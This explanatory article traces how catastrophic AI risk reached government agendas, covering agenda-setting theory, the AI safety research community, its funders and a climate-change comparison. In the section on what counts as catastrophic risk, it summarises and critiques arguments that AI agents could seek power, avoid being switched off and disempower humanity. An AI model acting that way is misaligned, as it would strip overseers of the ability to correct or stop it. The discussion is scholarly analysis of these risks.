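# Issue Entrepreneurs and the Rise of Catastrophic AI Risk on Policy Agendas

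## What a policy agenda is and who tries to change it

A policy agenda is the short list of issues that officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. Political scientists call the process by which issues join or leave that list agenda setting. Governments can attend to only a few issues at once, so most never reach the agenda. Over roughly a decade, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control did reach it. In 2014 the subject was confined to a small circle of researchers and philosophers. By the end of 2026 governments had held summits on it, California had passed a law about it, and members of the US Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks.

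### Public, policy and decision agendas

The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which shaped much of the later research, distinguishes between conditions and problems. A condition is an unwelcome fact that people put up with, and it becomes a problem when people come to believe that somebody ought to act on it. Suppose drivers speed past a primary school, and for years residents grumble but nobody expects the council to do anything. This condition can become a problem even if the traffic stays the same, for example when a family moves in from a town where cars slow down near schools, or when a driver hits a child.

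The public agenda is the broad set of issues that a community thinks its government should deal with. Speeding outside a school is on the public agenda once parents discuss it and the local paper prints letters about it. It reaches the policy agenda when the council's engineers start counting cars and councillors ask them for the figures. It reaches the decision agenda, the part of the policy agenda that is up for a decision, when the council schedules a vote on a lower speed limit. An issue can stay at any of these levels for years, and it can slip back.

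*The Politics of Agenda-Building* (Cobb and Elder, 1971) drew an early version of this distinction. Its "systemic" agenda, which corresponds to the public agenda, holds every controversy that people accept as a legitimate concern of the political community. An "institutional" agenda is the list of concrete items that a particular body has scheduled for serious consideration, such as a legislature's calendar or a court's docket. Kingdon later split the official agenda into the issues officials are paying attention to and the issues they are about to decide.

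Cobb and Elder expected institutional agendas always to lag behind the systemic one, partly because decision makers favour old business. Medical care, for example, kept returning to Congress through the 1950s and early 1960s until a law passed. They also argued that officials control access to the agenda and bargain with one another over which issues get on it, and that some matters seem to fall outside government's role, as federal aid to education did for decades in the United States. They thought the lag would grow in times of war, depression or technological change. They argued from examples and did not measure agendas, so this is a hypothesis, though a plausible one for AI.

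Policymakers do not always follow public concern, either. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reports work by Schiff (2024) on social media and the US Congress. Schiff found that public attention to AI led policymakers' attention when people discussed its economic side, but not when they discussed ethics, even though policymakers were themselves growing more interested in ethics. Schiff's categories do not isolate catastrophic risk, so the finding bears on it only indirectly, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming that legislators took up the issue because voters were talking about it.

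### What counts as catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or extinction, through misuse or through systems acting on their own. The term excludes other harms of AI, such as biased hiring software, lost jobs and faked videos, unless they lead to something on that scale.

In the misuse form, a person, group or state does harm that AI makes possible or easier. The usual examples are an engineered pathogen and an attack on the computers that run power or water supplies. In the loss-of-control form, nobody intends the disaster. An AI system pursues a goal its makers did not want it to have, and people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

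Some writers describe a slower route in which no machine turns hostile. The ecologist Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagined superintelligence arriving in an almost unrestrained market economy after engineers had solved the technical problem of giving it the right goals. Automated firms compete, and those that keep most of their earnings grow fastest. Wages, dividends and taxes reduce what a firm keeps, so competition pushes them towards the minimum. In the end firms mostly buy from other firms, and people, including the former owners and managers, have neither income nor a say. The result of this thought experiment depends on assuming that politics barely restrains the market. It matters here because the remedy would be economic policy, whereas the loss-of-control story seems to call first for better engineering.

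The loss-of-control argument has received the closest scrutiny. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a version by Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, in six steps, all of them claims about the world by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, systems that plan and act towards goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
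3. Aligned agents, those with the goals people want them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe relies heavily on an idea that philosophers call instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent's final goal is, it will probably be easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the agent off. So agents with very different goals may all have reason to seek power.

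Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that the rest of the argument follows. Money would help with many of his aims, he observes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument needs the much stronger premise that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He finds no good case for that premise. AI systems do sometimes learn the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems and fall far short of the failure the argument requires.

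He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect every living human with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is the weaker part of his case, since a good answer to a hypothetical question is little evidence of how a system will behave during a long task with real tools. His point about the missing premise does not depend on it. Still, a gap in the argument for danger does not show that AI is safe, and governments often act on unproven risks. The objection also does not apply to misuse, which can happen even if the AI has no ambitions of its own.

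### Issue entrepreneurs and their relatives

An issue entrepreneur is a person or group that invests time, money or reputation to get a problem recognised and acted on. For example, a parent campaigning about traffic outside a school might spend her evenings counting cars, pay for leaflets and put up with neighbours who think she is a crank.

The idea of investment comes from Kingdon. Mintrom's *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* quotes his list of what policy entrepreneurs put in: "time, energy, reputation, and sometimes money", all "in the hope of a future return". The return may be a policy they believe in, the satisfaction of taking part, or a better job. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, adds that entrepreneurs in public life find unmet needs, choose solutions, bear the personal, political or economic risk of proposing them,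 and build teams. For people who warned early about AI, the main stake was reputation. Pueyo conceded at the start of his paper that the prospect of superintelligence "might seem fanciful".

Lobbying differs from issue entrepreneurship because lobbyists press a client's case on officials for a fee, usually on matters already under discussion, and the client bears most of the loss if the case fails. An ordinary interest group, such as a motorists' association, defends its members' long-term interests across many issues. Mintrom reports that Kingdon distinguished policy entrepreneurs from typical interest group leaders. Signé instead counts interest groups, advocates and lobbyists as "visible" policy entrepreneurs, and academics and analysts as "hidden" ones. The two positions are compatible if "entrepreneur" describes a role rather than an occupation. A lobbyist would then be acting as an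 issue entrepreneur when she stakes her own standing on getting a neglected problem noticed, while a professor who only answers a committee's questions would not.

The policy entrepreneur who matters for Kingdon's theory promotes a particular solution and waits for a chance to attach it to a problem. One example is a council engineer who has had a design for speed humps ready since 2009. Kingdon's own definition was broader and included "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas", but people who work only for the prominence of an idea are closer to issue entrepreneurs in general. The political scientist Åsa Knaggård uses the term "problem brokers" for people who press a problem without proposing a remedy. The difference matters in practice, since one condition of success listed by Petridou and colleagues is having the solution ready before drawing attention to the problem.

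A norm entrepreneur, a term from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, tries to establish a new standard of proper behaviour. An example is a campaigner who wants drivers everywhere to feel ashamed of driving fast past a school, whatever the speed limit. In *Transnational policy entrepreneurs and the cultivation of influence*, Stone distinguishes norm entrepreneurs and activist networks from policy entrepreneurs, who work inside policymaking circles or close to them. Her case study is the International Crisis Group, a non-governmental organisation whose key staff are largely former politicians and diplomats.

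A person or company can play several of these roles in a single year. Signé cites research by Khanal and colleagues, who call the largest technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs" because they highlight some problems over others, offer their own platforms as the solution and pay for lobbying and research. An AI company that warns about AI may therefore be hoping for a safer world, a favourable rule or both, and the warning alone is not enough to tell which.

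Issue entrepreneurs can work hard for an issue and still fail to get it heard. In *"Lost" Causes*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter examined why leading advocacy networks neglect so many serious issues. According to a review in E-International Relations, she attributed much of this neglect to "gatekeepers" such as the United Nations and Amnesty International, whose support an issue entrepreneur needs. One of her three cases was the campaign against "killer robots", weapons that would choose their own targets.

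### Three theories and a short chronology

Three theories of how issues reach governments help to explain what happened with AI. Kingdon's multiple streams model explains why an issue moves when it does. Problems, proposals and political circumstances develop separately until somebody can join them during a "policy window", which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's theory of transnational advocacy networks describes the people who carry an issue between countries, who are activists, experts, foundations and officials with shared values who exchange information. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy*, Hall, Reiners and colleagues credit such networks with influence on disarmament, climate change and human rights. Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle describes how a standard spreads. A few people persuade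 others to support it, many governments then adopt it quickly, and it finally becomes a habit that hardly anyone questions.

The idea of dangerous machines existed long before it reached any agenda. In Pueyo's chronology, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1961 that AI could have catastrophic results, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine might improve itself repeatedly until it became "ultraintelligent". For decades this remained, in Kingdon's terms, a condition at most. Even the researchers who took it seriously mostly treated it, Pueyo complained, as a technical challenge for programmers, which gave officials nothing to do. In 2015 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the journal *Science*, "I'm not aware of any large movement calling for regulation", and explained that nobody knew how to write such rules.

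| Date | Event | Agenda reached |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Edge of the public agenda |
| October 2016 | White House advisers see little reason for superintelligence to affect current policy | Public agenda only |
| September 2021 | UK government names the long-term risk in its National AI Strategy | Policy agenda, UK |
| May 2023 | AI scientists and company heads sign a one-sentence warning of extinction | Public agenda, several countries |
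| November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit | Policy agenda, international |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes an AI safety bill, SB 1047 | Decision agenda, California |
| February 2025 | Paris summit gives most of its attention to investment and opportunity | Policy agenda, lower down |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs a narrower law, SB 53 | Decision agenda, California |
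| September 2026 | Members of Congress introduce a bill to ban superintelligence | Decision agenda, US |
| December 2026 | The US bill has not become law | Decision agenda, US |

The older literature gave little reason to expect catastrophic AI risk to reach policy agendas. Cobb and Elder thought that new demands had the hardest time getting onto the agenda and that a group's social standing mattered a great deal. Their example was the American movement against the Vietnam War, which won little public support until business leaders, military men, clergy and senators joined the students. The people who warned about AI included eminent scientists, but they had no injured constituency and no disaster to point to. Even disasters often fail to move governments. Signé cites the political scientist Thomas Birkland's finding that a sudden shocking event does not open a policy window by itself, and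 that much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use it. With AI, the groups organised before any such event. They were few, and experts disagreed about whether the catastrophe they described could happen. Governments still held summits about it, and legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom went on to write bills.

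## The research community that raised the alarm

Academics and engineers made up most of the small groups that organised around AI catastrophe before 2023. Officials rely on such experts when a problem is too technical for them to judge alone, which can give the experts considerable power. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) described how this happens in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. A government that faces an unfamiliar danger, such as damage to the ozone layer, may not know its causes or the effects of acting, and so may not know where its own interests lie. It asks specialists, who supply both the facts and an interpretation that makes some policies look sensible and others pointless. If the specialists then take posts in ministries and international organisations, their view can outlast the crisis that first led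 officials to consult them.

Haas called such a group an epistemic community: a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

1. **Values.** They hold common principles that give them a reason to act.
2. **Causal beliefs.** They agree on what produces the problem, and therefore on how a policy might change the outcome.
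3. **Standards of validity.** They agree on how to weigh evidence and decide whether a claim in their field is true.
4. **A policy aim.** They direct their professional skills at a common set of problems, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

Members of a profession share methods but not a cause. In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesians who work together on particular projects could be an epistemic community. Members of an interest group do share a cause, but Haas thought they would carry on even if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate.

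### Values, beliefs and aims before 2023

Much of the early work on AI catastrophe took place at Oxford, where Nick Bostrom headed the Future of Humanity Institute. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and, from October 2016, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in August 2016. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, brought the academics together with people who built AI. Its January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico led to a research agenda and an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed. Its January 2017 meeting at Asilomar, California, led to a list of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) lists these events and includes OpenAI, founded in December 2015, among the field's new organisations.

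The research community consisted of a small core who worked mainly on catastrophic AI risk and a much larger circle who signed the letters. Haas's tests give different results for the two groups.

The best evidence on the core's values comes from *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss 2024), a three-year study of lawyers and other advocates concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin for humanity. John Bliss, a law professor, interviewed 53 people and sat in on 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project, which students and a visiting professor founded at Harvard Law School in 2020. These advocates took their method from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. They start with no favourite cause and compare causes by how many people each affects and how badly, how neglected it is, and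 how much anyone can improve matters. Then they work backwards from the chosen goal to everyday tasks.

One interviewee wanted to treat everyone as equal "not just in space, but also in time", so that people not yet born count as well. Most were reluctant to embrace utilitarianism fully, and some described themselves as two-thirds utilitarian, but they clearly had enough in common to pass Haas's test of shared values. Bliss is a sympathetic observer who came to agree with much of what the group believed, kept attending its meetings and invited members to comment on a draft. The lawyers he studied also arrived late, so his account shows what the core's culture had become by the early 2020s but is only weak evidence of what it was in 2015. Members of the larger circle had agreed that AI should be safe and beneficial, which hardly anybody opposes.

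The core also agreed on which dangers mattered most. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford institute, estimated a one in ten chance that AI with the wrong goals would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He put engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each. Bliss notes that researchers in the field warn that such figures could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction. The core still used the ranking to decide where to spend its effort. The larger circle did not share this view of the dangers. Bliss cites a June 2023 *New York Times* report that many AI specialists had found such scenarios implausible until a year or so earlier.

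The policy aim was vaguer. The agenda that came out of Puerto Rico was for research, and when people linked to the core later proposed particular laws, they disagreed. In 2023 some wanted the US government to license companies that build advanced AI, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, objected that licensing "looks like picking winners". The core agreed that governments should take the danger seriously. That is enough to get an issue onto the policy agenda, but an issue also needs a proposal to reach the decision agenda.

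### Disagreement among the experts

Haas's test of shared standards is the hardest one for this community to pass. Haas asked only for standards that a community defines for itself, doubted that outsiders could always apply them, and expected members to go on arguing among themselves. Read this way, the core passes the test. Bliss found that its members stated how confident they were in a claim, revised their views openly, were suspicious of certainty and offered prizes for the best criticism of their own conclusions.

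Critics can reply that rules for civil debate about the future are a poor substitute for agreed evidence. Atmospheric scientists could measure ozone, but AI researchers have no past extinctions caused by AI to study. They have relied on surveys, thought experiments, theorems and small laboratory examples, and have never agreed on which of these would settle the question.

The surveys show how divided the wider field is. Bliss cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which nearly half of the AI researchers surveyed put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. In another, which *Time* reported in January 2024, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction. Campaigners can truthfully report that half of AI experts see at least a 5 per cent chance of disaster, while opponents can use the same result to report that the typical expert thinks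 disaster very unlikely. People who worry about the subject may also be more likely to respond to surveys about it. The surveys are good evidence that concern extended well beyond a fringe, but not that there was a consensus.

Technical knowledge may not be what divides the experts. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, looked at a prior question, whether AI that matches people across many tasks will transform society at all. They call those who expect it to do so transformationalists and those who doubt it sceptics, and they trace the dispute to three questions:

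- whether intelligence can exist outside biology
- over what period anyone can sensibly predict technology
- whether progress keeps accelerating or levels off

Knowing how to train a neural network does not settle questions about AI's long-term effects. Transformationalists differ in how strongly they state their claims. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge treated a radical break in human history as inevitable. Nick Bostrom thought it likely, provided that technological development continues and superintelligence is feasible. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and explained his own worry by saying that he was "mildly depressed".

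Fisher and Severini conclude that governments should broaden whom they count as experts. They complain that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in responding to the 2023 extinction warning, passed over deep divisions among the people who understood the technology. The complaint is fair, though later developments have weakened the sceptics' case. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of this research and known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they once did. It cites faster progress, AI agents that write software and the leading companies' revenue. These developments strengthen the case that AI will change society a great deal, but they are much weaker evidence that the change will be catastrophic.

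Philosophers have attacked that further step. Thorstad, who rejects the argument that AI systems would seize power, writes that informal versions of it persuaded few opponents, so some of its supporters tried to prove it mathematically. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a model in which an agent's power is its ability to reach valuable states in the future. They set out to show that, in a certain sense, most reward functions (rules that score how good an outcome is) favour keeping options open. Being switched off leaves few options, so an agent would usually have a reason to avoid it.

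Thorstad answers that such theorems do not show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Engineers do not pick reward functions at random, so a result about most possible reward functions may be weak evidence about the few they choose. Thorstad also finds that researchers define "misaligned" differently, some by an agent's goals and others by its behaviour. On a loose definition, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned.

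Supporters can cite Adler (1992), which studied the American specialists whose ideas about nuclear arms control were the starting point for the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. These specialists formed several factions that agreed on enough to work together against their rivals. An epistemic community can therefore influence governments without agreeing on everything. The AI case is harder because many of the doubters are experts in the same field. Haas placed groups with shared interests but a disputed knowledge base alongside interest groups and social movements. The core seems to have been an epistemic community by its own standards, but AI researchers as a whole seem not to have been one on the question of catastrophe.

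It is uncertain whether the core would withdraw if it turned out to be wrong. One of Bliss's interviewees said that anybody who proved AI safety was not a big risk "would be celebrated". The Legal Priorities Project once changed its main subject from engineered pandemics to AI, but it did so because new openings for legal and political action had appeared. Nobody has seen how the community would respond to strong evidence that the danger is small, and it is hard to say what that evidence would look like.

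### How the researchers reached officials

Belfield, who worked at the Cambridge centre, asked why activism by people in AI had succeeded between 2013 and 2019. He interviewed activists and diplomats and applied two theories, one about expertise and one about workers' bargaining power. For the first, he used five conditions from Cross's *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013). Experts are more persuasive when the issue is uncertain and prominent, when they can reach decision-makers and understand them, and when respected data exist and the experts' goals suit existing institutions. They also do better early on, or while technical staff are still handling the issue, and they need to be credible and more united than their opponents.

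Belfield judged that people in AI met most of these conditions, and he credited the activism of 2015 with shaping the first debates about safe and beneficial AI. His second theory was that employers had to listen to skilled AI workers because such workers were scarce. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Defense Department, and the company announced that it would not renew the contract. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

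Belfield's "AI community" included campaigners against autonomous weapons and biased software. His paper mainly describes successes, so it cannot show that the five conditions caused them. His forecast has held up fairly well. He expected the subject to lose its novelty and become more partisan, and the political attacks on effective altruism in 2026 suggest that it has. But he also thought that sudden jumps in AI capabilities would keep creating new problems for officials.

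The research community worked deliberately to gain access to government. In an internal plan that Bliss saw, the Legal Priorities Project hoped that policymakers would learn about and value research on existential risk. Its members would build relationships with officials and encourage affiliates to take up careers in policy. They ran summer fellowships for law students, then advised governments on AI rules, and later hired a small litigation team that included a Dutch judge. Students started groups on existential risk at Stanford, Cambridge, Harvard and MIT. In Nairobi, a member of the project taught about sixty law students for eleven weeks. Some of them at first found concern for the far future "almost ridiculous" beside poverty and corruption. By the end, according to the organiser's own survey, the students rated people of the far future as most deserving of concern.

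The advocates mostly avoided mass campaigning because they feared that a broad movement would politicise the issue and weaken their careful way of setting priorities. They dwelt on uncertainty among themselves but played it down with policymakers because, as one advocate put it, officials needed "a different dialect". This is ordinary political sense, but officials may have heard a more confident message than the researchers gave one another.

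The research community made progress before the public took much notice. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires federal agencies to assess and reduce existential risk. Bliss writes that the community's members played a leading part in many such efforts. He withholds most details to protect confidences, so his study does not show how much they contributed to that law.

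### Fellowships and money

Haas thought experts gained lasting influence by taking posts inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, made that easier in Washington by paying the salaries of technology specialists on temporary placements. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows this, and older programmes such as TechCongress also pay for congressional fellows. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) counted more than a dozen AI fellows paid by Horizon in Senate offices and congressional committees, at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks. Three senators who led the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

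Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon in 2022. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It says it began supporting AI safety in 2015. By November 2025, when it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The table lists some of its grants. The sums up to 2023 come from Politico, and those for 2026 come from the funder.

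| Recipient | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for safety work | $30 million | 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million | Before its 2019 launch |
| CSET, further grant | $42 million | 2021 |
| First Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
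| RAND Corporation, a think tank, for AI risk | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, for biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |
| Resolution, a new alignment research organisation | $160 million | 2026 |
| Redwood Research, a safety laboratory | Over $70 million for two years | 2026 |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | $68 million for three years | 2026 |

Funding for Horizon's first fellows was tiny compared with the $97 million for CSET. Placing staff in Congress was one of the cheapest items on the list and perhaps one of the most useful.

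Spending has since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. It has also widened its base of donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, more than $200 million of that year's giving, across all causes, came from donors other than the couple's foundation.

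Other funders are much smaller. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 list whose compiler warns that many figures are best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving has about 70 staff working on AI safety grants. It forecasts 2026 spending of $350 million by the adviser Longview Philanthropy and $250 million by the OpenAI Foundation. Its forecasts total nearly $1.8 billion, with some money counted twice. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure, totaling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The single grant to Resolution was more than four times that total.

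### The charge that donors bought influence

In the Politico article, critics of this network argued that a wealthy donor was paying people who helped write laws governing companies to which he had ties, and that this pushed aside harms AI was already causing. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy officer, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on the company's board. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

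Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected licensing to entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Many critics make similar arguments about industry interest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would give AI one short burst of attention. He feared that if lawmakers used it on speculative dangers, they would never get to the present ones.

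Those accused denied nearly all of it:

- Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He said many of the groups it funded did not share its worries about catastrophe.
- Levine also argued that rules on the most powerful models would cost rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic the most, and so would help smaller rivals.
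- Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not send fellows to particular offices.
- RAND and CSET said that donors did not control their research or recommendations.
- Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into his philanthropy.
- Senators' offices said that senators made the decisions and senior staff supervised the fellows.

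The denial of screening is a little too strong. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, it praised ideological diversity and said candidates need not hold any particular worldview.

The RAND case shows how hard it is to establish who influenced whom. In April 2023, the month of RAND's $5.5 million grant for AI risk, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to an outside group and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman said this was because the proposal was unfinished, and that the grants had no bearing on the recommendations. Alstott and Matheny had both worked in the Biden White House before the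 grant, and both belonged to the effective altruist community. The donor may well have paid people who already agreed with it to work on the subject full time, without changing anyone's mind.

Politico had strong evidence of placements and grants but identified no bill that a fellow had altered at a funder's request. A donor can still affect which subjects Congress hears about without giving orders. Raji's allies, among them the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League, held their own briefing at the Capitol in September 2023, but she thought they were badly outmatched in money and organisation. Both sides agreed that the opening existed because Congress had too few technical staff of its own. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from, a remedy that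 would work whether or not anyone had acted in bad faith.

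## Comparison with climate change: expert warning and industry opposition

Scholars often use climate change as an example of an epistemic community. *Governments*, Hughes's chapter on how states take part in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, quotes the political scientist Matthew Paterson. He thought that the growth of such a community could plausibly explain how climate became an international political issue, and that the IPCC showed it "at its most organised". Haas himself was sceptical, and saw the IPCC as an attempt by governments to control scientists whose issue had climbed the agenda too fast. The two views fit different stages, since experts first brought climate change to governments, which then decided what kind of expert body they would listen to.

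### From Villach to Toronto

Physicists worked out in the nineteenth century that some gases warm the planet, and scientists have monitored carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and Antarctica since the late 1950s. For decades this research had little effect on policy, and even the First World Climate Conference in 1979 ended without a call for action. The conference did lead to a series of workshops in Villach, Austria, sponsored by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and a council of scientific unions. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, treats the 1985 workshop as the turning point. The scientists, attending as individuals, agreed that temperatures would rise more in the first half of the twenty-first century than ever before in human history. They urged scientists and policymakers to start examining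 policies together. Warrilow (2017), who advised the British government on climate science from 1988 to 2016, also says scientists were the first to alert politicians, as they were with the ozone layer.

UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, wanted a treaty straight away. He had just helped negotiate one on ozone, and he wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to press for action. In July 1986 the three sponsors set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases with six members, two from each sponsor. The group had no duty to report to any government, and one member, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, recalled that it "had no money and no muscle".

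Another member, Gordon Goodman, obtained a grant from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy. The workshops produced a proposal that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade and set a maximum rate of sea level rise of between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade. Agrawala objects that deciding which rate of warming is dangerous is a value judgement, which scientists were not qualified to make for others. A private foundation therefore paid for expert advocacy on climate long before Open Philanthropy did so on AI. But the climate experts offered governments numerical targets within two years of their first joint warning, and the AI researchers had nothing comparable.

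The public took notice of climate change in the summer of 1988, during a heat wave and drought in North America. On 23 June James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a US Senate committee that he was 99 per cent confident the warming trend was real. A few days later a large conference in Toronto called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005, a target that a small group of energy experts had drawn up. The experts also had luck. In notes on the literature about climate governance, Allan lists Bolin's circle of activist scientists alongside the heat wave and the general worry about the environment that followed the discovery of the ozone hole. Franz, in *The Development of an International Agenda*, adds the success of the ozone negotiations.

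### Why governments created their own panel

The WMO's executive council asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change in June 1987, before the Bellagio meeting and a year before Hansen's testimony. Agrawala shows that these dates do not fit the many accounts that trace the founding of the IPCC in 1988 from the workshops through Toronto. The events of 1988 may have made governments more interested in the new panel, but they played no part in the decision to create it.

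That decision grew out of an argument inside the US government over how to answer Tolba's letter:

- The Environmental Protection Agency had warned in 1983 of possibly catastrophic effects. It and the State Department were open to a treaty but wanted governments involved in settling the disputed science first.
- The Department of Energy complained that government officials had not prepared the Villach findings. It had its own assessment under way and was competing for the same scientists, which Agrawala thinks may explain some of its resentment.
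- The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and the likely policies expensive.

An assessment run by governments gave opponents of a treaty more time and gave supporters a process that could make one possible. American officials and the WMO also reportedly wanted to stop Tolba from dominating climate policy as he had dominated ozone policy. Allan writes that governments created the panel to "reassert governmental control" over the scientific process. The evidence supports this, though some of the officials who wanted control also wanted a treaty.

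The IPCC first met in November 1988, with Bolin in the chair and delegates from 30 countries. Britain led the working group on science, the Soviet Union the one on impacts and the United States the one on responses. Governments nominate authors, elect the panel's leaders and approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. They also review the much longer full reports, but not for line-by-line approval. Jean Ripert, who chaired the treaty negotiations, thought this arrangement had taught many officials about the problem and so made them more willing to negotiate. Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, seven years after the Villach warning.

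Agrawala also asks whether governments could have signed a basic climate treaty in 1985. He judges that the evidence on climate was at least as strong then as the evidence on ozone had been before the ozone treaty, and probably much stronger than the evidence on acid rain had been before the 1979 treaty on air pollution. But influential governments had pressed for action on ozone and acid rain, and no such coalition had formed on climate. A serious response to climate change also meant rebuilding the energy supply of whole economies. This case fits poorly with the theory of epistemic communities, since the climate warning was at least as well supported but led to slower action. Expert agreement helped to get climate onto the policy agenda, but the cost of the remedy mattered more once governments had to decide.

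### What agenda status did not bring

In the 1992 climate convention, rich countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the target was not binding. Oil, coal, car and electricity companies and their trade associations had already formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989. It lobbied against mandatory cuts and stressed doubts about the science until it closed in 2002.

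In July 1997, a few months before governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set new limits for rich countries alone. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. The sharpest partisan division came later. The United States joined the 2015 Paris Agreement under Obama, left it under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump.

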